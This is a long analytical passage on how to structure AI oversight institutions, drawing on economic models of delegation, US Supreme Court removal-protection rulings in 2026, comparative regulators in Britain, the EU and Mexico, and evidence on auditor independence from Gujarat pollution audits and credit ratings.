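Eggertsson and Le Borgne (2005), in *Dynamic Incentives and the Optimal Delegation of Political Power*, assume that politicians and technocrats have the same preferences. They differ only in that a technocrat keeps the job for two periods, while a politician must win an election after the first. The technocrat has more reason to learn the job because she is certain to be there in the second period to use what she learns, but nobody can remove her if she turns out to be bad at it.

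In one example, an official has to predict which of two situations will occur. Her chance of being right is one half plus her ability plus her effort, and in the second period she also benefits from her earlier effort. Half the candidates have an ability of zero and the other half 0.2. In the first period, the technocrat's effort is 0.02 and the politician's is 0.018, and the incumbent politician chooses to delegate. If the better candidates instead have an ability of 0.4, the incumbent keeps the decision.

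The gain from delegating in this example is tiny. When the better candidates have an ability of 0.2, Eggertsson and Le Borgne's formulas imply an average of about 1.25 right decisions out of two under either arrangement, with the technocrat ahead by less than 0.001. At 0.4, the technocrat averages 1.45 right decisions and elected officials average 1.48, because voters can replace an official who was wrong. Eggertsson and Le Borgne chose the numbers only to show that either arrangement can do better. They also find that delegation becomes more attractive as experience matters more.

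In Maskin and Tirole's model, politicians pander to hide aims that voters would reject. Officials in Eggertsson and Le Borgne's model have no such aims to hide, but they follow public opinion to avoid being wrong alone. If an official opposes a popular war and it succeeds, she alone looks foolish, whereas if she supports it and it fails, everyone made the same mistake. Regulators might face similar pressure to approve an AI system that everybody expects to be safe, though an elected regulator would feel it more.

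Uncertainty about ability favours the bureaucrat in Alesina and Tabellini's model of technocrats, because it makes her work harder to look able, but it favours the politician in Eggertsson and Le Borgne's, because voters can correct a bad choice. The second argument seems more relevant to a new AI agency, since its candidates will lack a track record and a bad head might stay for years. A shorter term would limit the damage but give the head less reason to learn the job.

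### When public pressure makes a regulator hide a problem

Voters can push an official into bad decisions even when she cares only about their welfare and their anger. Agur (2021), in *Politically Robust Financial Regulation*, models a government that does not care about bank profits and that no lobby has influenced. Taxes fund deposit insurance, so the public pays when a bank fails, and it punishes the government when it learns that a bank is insolvent. The public always finds out if the government closes the bank, but it might not notice if the bank stays open. An open bank can also take one more bet, which may make it solvent again but will probably increase its losses.

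Suppose a bank is short by 2. The bet has a 40% chance of success, and if it fails, the shortfall grows by 5. Closing the bank costs the public 2, while the bet costs it 0.6 × 7, or 4.2, on average, so a government that felt no pressure would close the bank. Now suppose the public's anger costs the government 10, and the public has a 30% chance of noticing the insolvency while the bank is open. Closing the bank costs the government 2 + 10 = 12. Allowing the bet costs it

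0.4 × (0.3 × 10) + 0.6 × (7 + 10) = 11.4,

so it keeps the bank open. If the public had a 50% chance of noticing, the bet would cost the government 12.2 and it would close the bank. It would also do so if public anger cost it 7 instead of 10.

Agur therefore suggests either a better-informed public or a regulator independent enough to ignore public anger. The same incentive could affect a government that had approved an AI model and later learned it was dangerous. Withdrawing the model would reveal the mistake, while leaving it in use might give the developer time to fix it quietly.

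He also finds that making rules more credible can lead a government to choose less strict ones. A government that expects to weaken its rule later may start with a strict one to compensate. The harder its rules are to reverse, the less it needs to do this, and in some cases it will allow bets that it would otherwise have banned. Making an AI safety law hard to repeal could similarly lead a government to write a weaker law.

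### Elected regulators and elected judges

Some American states elect the officials who regulate electricity prices, while in others politicians appoint them. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, argue that elected regulators can be expected to favour consumers more than appointed ones do. Voters choose a governor on many issues, and electricity regulation is rarely an important one. The governor can therefore please the power companies by appointing a friendly regulator and lose few votes. When voters elect the regulator separately, they judge her mainly on her regulatory policy.

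Besley (2002), a summary also titled *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, describes how they tested this. They compared long-run electricity prices from 1960 to 1997 in about 40 states that had not changed how they chose regulators, allowing for differences in costs, population and economic conditions. Households in states with elected regulators paid about $60 a year less, at 1992 prices. Those states were also less likely to pass changes in costs on to customers. But they also had more power interruptions between 1984 and 1997, which suggests that companies may have invested less in the network.

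Elections may not cause all of these differences. Only 14 states elected their regulators in 1960, and 11 in 1997, and states that choose to elect them may differ in other ways. An earlier review found little difference for the average customer. Besley thinks the newer evidence is better because it follows states over many years, but he accepts that nobody yet understands well why states choose one method over the other.

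The result on prices suggests that appointed regulators also face pressure. A power company can influence an appointed regulator through the politicians who choose her, and this may lead to regulatory capture, in which an overseer serves those it oversees instead of the public. AI companies could do the same if voters cared little about AI policy when they chose a government. The power interruptions suggest that elected regulators may favour low prices, which customers see on every bill, over reliability, which they notice only when it fails. Safety work on AI models has the same disadvantage as spare capacity in a power network, because voters are likely to notice a lack of either only after something goes wrong.

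Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, studied judges who must stand for re-election. Voters know little about most sentences, so one publicized case can decide what they think of a judge, and they are more likely to notice a sentence that is too light than one that is too heavy. This gives judges a reason to be harsher before an election. In 22,095 Pennsylvania criminal cases from the 1990s, Huber and Gordon found that sentences became harsher as elections approached. They attribute between 1,818 and 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect, or roughly 30 to 45 days per case.

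The timing makes this fairly strong evidence that elections change decisions, since the severity of the crimes is unlikely to follow the judges' electoral calendar. It is weaker evidence that elections make decisions worse. The public might have wanted heavier sentences all along, in which case the judges were at fault for ignoring this until an election was near. But if voters notice only one kind of mistake, they will push officials to avoid that kind, whatever the public would want if it knew more. With AI, this pressure might reverse suddenly. Before an accident, voters may notice mostly the products that a regulator has delayed, and afterwards mostly the ones she allowed.

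### Two decisions about a dangerous model

Whether to release an AI model depends on how dangerous it is and on how much danger the public should accept in return for its benefits. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that would give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. Someone has to find out whether a particular model would do so, and someone has to decide where to set the limit.

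Determining whether the model exceeds the limit meets all three of Maskin and Tirole's conditions for using an unelected official: most voters don't know the answer, tests are expensive, and the public may not learn for years whether the official was right. The work also needs specialized ability, which is Alesina and Tabellini's reason for choosing a bureaucrat.

However, Maskin and Tirole assume that officials always know the right answer. Suppose instead that the expert is right only 85% of the time, and that an expert with other aims reports the opposite of what she believes. The report is then correct with probability 0.15 + 0.7c. The expert does better than voters who would guess right 55% of the time if c is above 0.57, and better than voters who would guess right 70% of the time if c is above 0.79. An unelected expert still looks better for a technical finding, provided the government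 appoints someone who wants to report it honestly. Maskin and Tirole's officials are drawn at random from a pool, whereas governments choose theirs. In the study of central bank governors, stronger legal protection often went with more political appointments.

Choosing the limit is more a matter of values. Voters know better than experts how much risk they would take for cheaper medicine or faster economic growth, so p should be higher. The choice also divides gains and losses between groups, may need to change with public opinion, and may require compensation for those who lose. Alesina and Tabellini's conditions therefore mostly favour a politician. Maskin and Tirole's argument about important decisions also favours a politician, but somewhat weakly, because people who remember a leader for taking the country to war are unlikely to remember one for preventing a disaster that nobody saw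 coming.

There are two objections to leaving the limit to politicians. First, Maskin and Tirole find that unelected officials do better when the majority's choice is likely to impose large losses on a minority. Second, many of the people an AI disaster would harm may live in other countries or be too young to vote. These are reasons to put some outer bounds on what politicians can accept, though democracies do not normally leave all such decisions to unelected officials.

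The other objection is time inconsistency, because the government may want to raise the limit once somebody has built a model that exceeds it. Politicians can therefore choose the limit, but only before developers make their plans, and changing it for a finished model has to be difficult. Britain divides responsibility for inflation in a similar way, in that politicians set a target in advance and a separate body acts on it.

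The two decisions seem to call for different deciders, but they are harder to separate than a target and an interest rate. Test results may be unclear, as Anthropic's were for biological weapons. Suppose an expert puts the chance that a model exceeds the limit at 30%. She must stop the release if the law requires a halt whenever that chance is above 10%, but must allow it if the law requires a halt only above 50%. The right percentage depends on how bad it would be to halt a safe model or release a dangerous one, which is a question for politicians. If they set the limit but not the percentage, the expert will have to decide how much risk the public takes.

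## Protection from dismissal and its legal limits

An expert who reports that an AI model exceeds a legal limit may lose her job for it, because a government that wants the model released can replace her with someone who interprets the tests differently. The best-known protection is for-cause removal, which lets a president dismiss an official only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty, and not over policy disagreements. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) struck down this protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and probably for the heads of most other agencies with power over companies.

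### What each protection blocks

Allowing removal only for cause can affect an overseer's decisions even when nobody is fired. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court majority reasoned that if the president could use any alleged misstep as a pretext for firing a Federal Reserve governor, the governor would know it and would consider it when deciding what to say and how to vote. An AI overseer under the same threat might soften a finding without being asked.

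Long, staggered terms limit how many seats one government can fill. The Federal Reserve's board has seven governors with 14-year terms, so a seat normally opens every two years and a president fills two in a four-year term. The FTC has five seats with seven-year terms, so a president can expect to fill about three, which is a majority. A single long term also avoids the dependence that reappointment can create. When James Madison proposed a fixed term for the Comptroller of the Treasury in 1789, he noted that the officer would depend on the Senate, because it would have to consent to each new term.

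No more than three of the five FTC commissioners may belong to one party. This party-balance rule still lets the majority decide as it likes, but it allows at least two people from outside that party to see the evidence and object publicly.

An agency with its own source of money is harder to punish through its budget. Congress does not control the Federal Reserve's budget, but most agencies need money from Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, pointed out that presidents also use the budget process to influence agencies.

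Even if an agency's head is well protected from dismissal, the staff who run its tests may not be. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority in *Slaughter*, noted that a 2026 rule moved tens of thousands of federal positions into a category that lacks the usual civil service protection against dismissal. An agency that cannot choose and keep its own specialists may have nobody who can dispute a developer's account of its model.

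Sotomayor argued that most of these devices fail without protection from dismissal. A president who can fire commissioners at will can get around party balance by dismissing everyone from the other party, and can end a seven-year term after one year. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had two commissioners instead of five.

### How often governors lose their jobs

Legal protection is easy to measure, but it may not reflect what happens in practice. In their 1992 study of central banks in up to 72 countries, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti therefore scored the law and also counted how often the governor changed, assuming that a governor who rarely outlasts a government probably takes orders from it. Turnover between 1950 and 1989 ranged from 0.03 changes a year in Iceland to 0.93 in Argentina, where a governor lasted about 13 months on average. Cukierman and his colleagues put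 the threshold for concern between 0.2 and 0.25 changes a year, because a governor who stays for less than four or five years has a shorter tenure than many elected governments.

Greater legal independence for central banks went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of governors was a better guide to inflation. The three economists recognized that a governor may keep the job for decades by doing what the government wants. Low turnover is therefore only weak evidence of independence, though high turnover is still a warning sign.

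Officials can also be protected in practice when the law does not protect them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has no statutory rule against dismissing its members. Gorsuch observed that this had generally not prevented the SEC from being independent, because courts and presidents treated its members as if they were protected. But such a custom lasts only as long as presidents accept it, and a new AI overseer would have no custom to rely on.

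### Why politicians give up the power to dismiss

Terry Moe argued in 1989 that politicians protect agencies because they expect to lose power. The politicians who control the government can design an agency, but a rival may later run it. Protection prevents the rival from redirecting the agency, though the designers also give up some of their own control.

Suppose a party values control of an AI agency in the next term at 10 and its rival's control of it at −5. A protected agency is worth 4 to the party whoever wins. If q is the party's chance of winning, an unprotected agency is worth

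10q − 5(1 − q) = 15q − 5,

so the party protects the agency if q is below 0.6.

Rui de Figueiredo showed in 2002 that two strong parties that expect to alternate in power for a long time may do better by leaving agencies unprotected and taking turns to run them. If each protects its own agencies, both spend their years in office working around the other's. A party that seldom governs gains little from this arrangement, so it is the most likely to protect its policies when it has the chance.

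Neither argument implies that the protected agency will do its job well. A government that favoured the AI industry could protect a lenient overseer just as firmly. Moe also found that an agency's opponents help to design it. In his account of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, business groups could not prevent its creation but won cumbersome procedures that made it less effective.

The other motive is credibility, the subject of Rogoff's work on central banks. Fabrizio Gilardi tested both motives in 2005 by scoring the legal independence of regulators in 17 West European countries and seven sectors. His score covered the terms of the agency's head and board, its relations with government and parliament, its control over money and staff, and its powers. Regulators of utilities such as electricity and telecommunications, where governments needed to reassure private investors, tended to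 be more independent than regulators of food safety or the environment. Independence was lower in countries where many political actors could block a change of policy. This fits the credibility argument, since governments have less need to delegate when their promises are already hard to reverse. Independence was also higher where governments faced a greater risk of replacement, as Moe would expect.

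The result for utilities is less clear than it looks, because European law required some separation between telecoms regulators and the companies they regulated. It is also slightly discouraging for AI safety, because an electricity regulator's independence reassures investors whose money the government wants, while an independent AI overseer would mostly reassure the public, as a food safety regulator does. Investors might prefer an AI overseer that the government could overrule.

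### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Trump v. Slaughter*

The US Constitution gives "the executive power" to the president and does not mention dismissal, apart from impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require the Senate's consent before the president fired a postmaster. Franklin Roosevelt later dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who opposed much of what Roosevelt wanted, and Humphrey's executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court unanimously upheld the commissioners' protection from dismissal. It ruled that the FTC's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", so its members did not need to answer to the president. Congress then created dozens of similar commissions.

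The Court went further in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) by upholding protection from dismissal for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials. As the law review article *A President Unbound* notes, Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion explicitly rejected the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president must control everyone who exercises executive power. But the justices also remarked that the FTC's powers would now count as executive to some degree, which undercut the Court's 1935 reasoning.

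Later cases narrowed the exception. In 2010 the Court rejected two layers of protection, in which one protected body supervises another. In *Seila Law* (2020) it rejected protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested in that case that Congress might solve the problem by turning the bureau into a commission with several members.

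Six years later, Roberts wrote the opinion that ruled out this solution. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic FTC commissioner in March 2025, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could do so, and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority considered the FTC executive because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house and sues in federal court. More generally, an agency that carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties" exercises executive power. A federal agency that could halt the release of an AI model would almost certainly meet that description.

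The ruling also weakens the motive that Moe described. In the example above, a party with a 20% chance of winning the next election would create a protected agency, worth 4 to it. If protection is impossible, the agency is worth 15 × 0.2 − 5 = −2, and the party would rather have no agency. Gorsuch raised a similar concern when he asked whether Congress would have given commissions so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. Congress cannot easily take that power back, since a president can veto the bill.

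### Knowing whom to blame

The majority defended its ruling partly on grounds of accountability. Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Voters cannot fire an FTC commissioner, but they can vote out a president who is responsible for her. He added that agencies independent of the president do not escape politics, because they tend to become more dependent on Congress, which controls their money and can call their members to account.

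Sotomayor replied that accountability to the president is one value among several, and that the Constitution leaves the balance to Congress and the president. In her view, they had reasonably decided that some work, such as regulating nuclear power, should depend on expertise as well as on who won the last election. Presidents also had influence without the power to dismiss commissioners at will. They usually chose the chair, and the FTC's priorities changed noticeably from one administration to the next.

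As a claim about good government, the majority's argument is strongest when voters can see a decision's result before the next election, as Maskin and Tirole's model implies. If a president allows the release of a dangerous AI model and the disaster comes six years later, the public will know whom to blame but will be too late to vote against him. The majority did not need to address this problem because it was interpreting the Constitution, not designing an agency. The ruling is therefore not evidence that presidential control produces better decisions about rare disasters.

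Gorsuch also warned that a company out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, but that presidents can now coordinate pressure from many. An AI overseer whom the president can dismiss at will could therefore be too harsh as well as too lenient. The president might have her approve a friendly developer's model and find fault with a critic's. Either would make the threat to halt unsafe systems less useful, since developers would have more reason to seek the president's favour than to do the safety work.

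### Why Lisa Cook stayed in office

In August 2025, President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. No president had ever fired a Fed governor. On the same day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Cook could stay in office while her case continued.

The majority held that the president had not given the governor the notice and the chance to respond that the Federal Reserve Act requires. It also held that courts can review whether he has a proper cause for dismissal, and that the law sets "a substantial threshold" for one. Whether a cause meets that threshold depends at least partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The underlying issue is whether the charge shows that she is unfit for the post or is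 an excuse to replace her with someone more agreeable.

The justices explained the exception for the central bank by its history. During the Revolutionary War, Congress had printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless. Roberts wrote that Congress realized it would "have to tie its own hands" by placing the power to create money elsewhere. The first two Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, were also largely free of presidential control, and the majority considered the Federal Reserve their successor. The argument for tying Congress's hands is very close to the economists' case for delegation. But the Court accepted it for monetary policy because the founding generation had acted on it, not because it is sound wherever a government faces temptation, and AI oversight has no obvious precedent from that period.

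The Court did not fully define "cause" or decide whether the allegations against Cook are true. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, told Semafor that it "remains to be seen" how the president would fare if he tried again to remove a governor. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the central bank as the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority in both cases. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting in *Cook*, thought the Court should not have reached the constitutional issue and saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

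Cook's case also shows that procedure can keep an official in office before a court settles the merits. She was still a governor ten months after the president's letter. A delay that long could be enough to make a halt believable, since it only has to outlast the run-up to a release. Slaughter, by contrast, was out of office while her case went on, because the Supreme Court suspended a lower court's order to reinstate her.

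### An overseer without executive power

*Slaughter* leaves room for Congress to protect leaders from dismissal at federal bodies that exercise no executive power. The Supreme Court wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and cited an older case which held that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" can qualify. An office that tested AI models and reported to Congress might therefore have protected leaders, but it could not order a developer to stop or sue one that refused. The law is unclear for offices with powers between these, such as one that could fine developers for denying it access.

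The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, is the obvious model. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. But this arrangement limits the office's powers, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, in that case by deciding on budget cuts. Congress can also stop funding its own offices, as it did in 1995 with the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science for more than 20 years.

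Even placing an office in the legislative branch may not protect its head from dismissal by the president. In May 2025, President Trump dismissed Shira Perlmutter, who ran the Copyright Office within the Library of Congress, a day after the office released a report on the use of copyrighted works to train AI. The timing does not prove that the report was the reason for her dismissal. The Supreme Court let her stay in office during her lawsuit but said that this was not a ruling on the merits.

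State agencies are another option, because *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers, not a governor's. California's privacy agency has a five-member board. The governor appoints two members, and the attorney general and the two houses of the legislature appoint one each. Whoever appointed a member can remove them at will, but no single politician can dismiss a majority. A state AI agency could divide appointments in the same way and also have the power to halt a release within the state. But Congress can override state law, and developers can threaten to move.

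A president cannot dismiss a private auditor, because the auditor does not work for the government. But if the auditor needs a government licence, an official who can withdraw it at will has nearly the same power. A law requiring a private auditor's approval for every AI release could also face legal challenges, because American courts have long been suspicious of giving private firms power over other firms.

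These options fit the division of labour in which an expert establishes the danger and a politician decides what to do. A protected office of Congress or a private auditor could publish a finding, and an official the president can dismiss would then have to act on it or explain why not. The finding makes inaction embarrassing, but it does not by itself solve the problem in the halting example, where the government knows the model is unsafe and still prefers to release it.

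Congress could also discourage dismissals. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress might require a minimum number of members, or a supermajority, before a commission can act. For an AI commission, the effect depends on what happens when it cannot act. Suppose it has five members and needs four to act. If developers may release models unless the commission objects, a president who wants a release can fire two members, and the commission will be unable to object. If developers need the commission's approval, the same dismissals prevent any developer from releasing a model until the Senate confirms replacements.

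In the second case, dismissal carries a penalty, as an override does in Lohmann's model of the central bank. A president might still accept the penalty once and then appoint more obedient members. The rule would also stop harmless models whenever the Senate was slow to confirm new members, which would give developers a good reason to demand its repeal.

### CAISI and the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary

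The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's existing AI testing body, has almost none of these protections. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, by executive action and without a law of its own. In June 2025, without needing a vote in Congress, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it a mission that placed more weight on American competitiveness and foreign AI systems.

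CAISI has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. This work is "of an investigative and informative nature", but CAISI falls outside the exception in *Slaughter* because it sits inside an executive department and works for the president's appointees. To protect the head of the testing program from dismissal, Congress would probably have to move the testing to a separate office, which would then lose easy access to the classified information and specialists that other executive agencies can share.

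Another problem with having no protection from dismissal is that outsiders mostly have to guess why someone left, as with the departures from CAISI in 2026. People may leave a small technical body for a better salary, after a policy dispute or because a superior wants them gone. A developer that suspects political pressure has less reason to take the body's next finding seriously. A law that requires a stated cause and a hearing lets outsiders tell a dismissal from a resignation. Counting departures, as Cukierman and his colleagues did for central banks, would give some indication of whether people are being forced out, but only after several years.

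The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that relies on private verifiers to assess AI developers, would have the Commerce Secretary appoint an Under Secretary. Officials appointed by a department head are "inferior officers", who are supervised by someone more senior and do not need Senate confirmation. The Supreme Court has twice allowed Congress to limit the dismissal of such officers, in 1886 and in *Morrison*. The Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* raises doubts about whether those limits are still valid and whether a president could fire such an officer directly.

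The majority opinion's wording gives some reason to fear that protection from dismissal could be lost more widely. Roberts quoted Madison's description of a chain of dependence that reaches down to "the lowest officers". Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, called some of the language "exceptionally broad", and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported her view that it could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. But the majority did not decide this question, and the earlier cases still stand.

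Before *Slaughter*, the Court had already described the exception as one for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. An official with real power over AI developers would fit that description badly. Even if Congress could protect the Under Secretary from dismissal, she would have to remain under supervision to count as an inferior officer, so the Secretary, whom the president can dismiss, might overrule her without dismissing her.

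A chain of this kind can still slow a president down. In 1973, Richard Nixon wanted to remove Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating Watergate. A regulation allowed Cox to be dismissed only for "extraordinary improprieties". The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than fire him, but the next official in line fired Cox the same evening. The dismissal badly damaged Nixon because the public was already following the investigation. Few people would notice if a Commerce Secretary replaced an Under Secretary after a dispute over test results.

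Requiring Senate confirmation would help a little, since senators could question a nominee about her ties to developers. It would protect the choice of overseer more than her later decisions.

### Britain, the European Union and Mexico

The UK AI Security Institute has a legal position similar to CAISI's. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the government created it without an act of Parliament. Its staff are civil servants. The government must by law recruit them on merit, and ministers do not normally hire or fire them personally. This gives the people who run the tests some protection, but ministers can change the institute's task or close it.

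Britain could give overseers much stronger protection from dismissal, because it has no equivalent of *Slaughter*. Members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee have fixed terms and can lose their seats only on grounds listed in an act of Parliament. Parliament could write the same rule for an AI overseer, though a later majority could repeal it.

The EU AI Office has stronger powers and a different kind of protection. It is a department of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models and can fine developers that break them. The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, but the AI Office has no independent board, and its head reports within the Commission. The office's protection comes from the Commission's own position. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, and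 the European Parliament can remove the Commission only as a whole, by a two-thirds vote. A national government therefore cannot simply dismiss the enforcer to protect a local AI company. But the Commission also negotiates on trade and promotes European industry, and nothing comparable shields the AI Office from those concerns.

Mexico used the strongest form of legal protection in 2013, when a constitutional amendment created an autonomous telecoms regulator, the Federal Telecommunications Institute, with seven commissioners on staggered nine-year terms. Mexico wanted to attract competitors to a market that one company dominated, and Gilardi found that this kind of credibility problem led governments to create independent utility regulators. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who disliked autonomous bodies, later left seats empty when terms ended, so that only four commissioners remained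 by 2022 even though he had dismissed no one.

In February 2024 he proposed to abolish the institute. In that year's elections, his party and its allies won a two-thirds majority in the lower house but fell three seats short in the Senate. Opposition senators then crossed over, and the coalition amended the constitution in December. In October 2025 a new commission replaced the institute, inside a federal digital agency that answers to the president. Constitutional protection had made the regulator hard to abolish only while no coalition had the votes to amend the constitution.

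It still delayed the closure. About 20 months passed between the proposal and the closure, longer than many AI developers take to build and release a model. An overseer with that much warning could finish its pending cases if it still had enough members to decide them.

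## Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit

In most audit markets, the client chooses the auditor, pays its fee and can replace it. A company that dislikes its private auditor can usually hire a different one the following year, whereas Mexico's government needed a constitutional amendment to abolish its telecoms regulator. An auditor is independent if it would write the same report whatever the client hoped to read, but this arrangement gives it a reason to consider the client's wishes.

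Suppose an auditor has four clients and earns a profit of 5 a year from each (the numbers are invented). A client that gets a good report always comes back, while one that gets a bad report leaves with probability 0.8. If the auditor values next year's profit at 0.9 of this year's, the future business of a client it never loses is worth 45. A truthful bad report therefore has an expected cost of 0.8 × 45 = 36. If the auditor writes a false good report and somebody exposes it, all four clients leave, which costs the auditor 180. The false report is therefore more profitable if the chance of exposure is below 36/180, or 20%.

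Auditors can be biased toward the companies that pay them even if nobody offers a bribe or mentions the next contract. Max Bazerman and two colleagues argued in 1997 that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they want to.

An auditor may also approve an unsafe AI model because it lacks the skill to find the danger or makes an honest mistake. Training would help an unskilled auditor, and repeating the test would catch some honest mistakes, but neither changes what an auditor loses when a client leaves. In pollution measurement, the pattern of errors helps to distinguish these cases, because honest errors should be too high about as often as too low, whereas a dependent auditor's errors mostly favour the client. This pattern is less useful for AI, because an incompetent evaluator who fails to bring out a model's dangerous ability will report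 that the model doesn't have it, and a dependent evaluator can produce the same report.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the client loses control over the auditor. Since 1996, the most polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire auditors, who measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements.

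The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. Of these, 240 kept the existing audit system. The researchers gave each of the other 233 a randomly chosen auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

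Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the plants where nothing had changed, which made it possible to compare the two systems.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

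"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but 59% exceeded it in the back-checks.

Lack of skill cannot explain this, because some audit firms could measure pollution properly when they had a reason to. These firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new one.

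About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of plants' readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it usually threatened to close a plant that was more than ten times over or to cut off its power. More honest reports seem to have reduced pollution only where a plant had good reason to expect a severe penalty.

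Duflo and colleagues can credit these results only to the whole package, since every plant in the new system got all of it. They have weaker evidence on the separate effects of accuracy bonuses and back-checks. Auditors' pollution readings had been falling but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. Audit firms also became more accurate at plants in the usual system after a surprise back-check at one of those plants. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money or pass it back to the client. They did not test random assignment by itself, so the case for a law that adopted it without back-checks would rest on theory. The experiment lasted only two years, and back-checkers might eventually start to collude with auditors.

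### When inspectors compete for customers

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, describes why many people favour private oversight of AI. Private verifiers are closer to the technology than a government agency, and competition is supposed to make them set better standards and keep them up to date. But if developers choose their verifier, the verifiers compete for the developers' business.

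Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, long dominated corporate bond ratings, until a third, Fitch, gained market share. In 2011, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that where Fitch grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less accurately. Kee-Hong Bae and two colleagues disputed this in 2015. After controlling for industry differences that might affect both Fitch's market share and ratings, they found no link between that share and the level of ratings.

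Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Günter Strobl and Han Xia of two rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

In 2013, Victor Bennett and three colleagues published a much larger study of vehicle inspections, covering 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed. The state restricted what garages could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways to attract drivers. AI auditors could also compete on price or technical skill, and might therefore feel less pressure to be lenient. But a developer stands to lose far more from a bad report than a driver does from a failed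 test.

### Reputation and the number of clients

The usual reply is that companies have no reason to hire an auditor known for leniency, because nobody will believe its reports. Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that this disciplines large auditors most, since they have the most to lose. In the earlier example, an auditor with four clients would profit from a false report if the chance of exposure was below 20%. An auditor with 30 clients would lose 1,350 if exposed, so the chance would have to be below about 2.7%. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so an auditor that specializes in them is bound to be closer to the four-client case.

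The example also assumes that clients leave an auditor once its false report is discovered. They will if their own customers, investors or regulators care whether the report is true. A bank that buys an AI system wants to know whether the system will leak its data, so the developer may pay more for an auditor the bank trusts. But a customer has less reason to pay for an honest report on whether the system could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Concern for their reputation therefore probably does more to keep auditors honest about risks to customers than about risks to other people.

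In a companion paper, Duflo and her colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. They also expect reputation to matter more in markets with a few large auditors, but think recent American history shows that it is not enough. Arthur Andersen, for example, was famous and had many clients, but it also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company whose accounts it audited. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the firm ignored signs of fraud. The scandal destroyed Arthur Andersen, but that risk had not kept its auditors honest.

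### Rewarding auditors for catching unsafe companies

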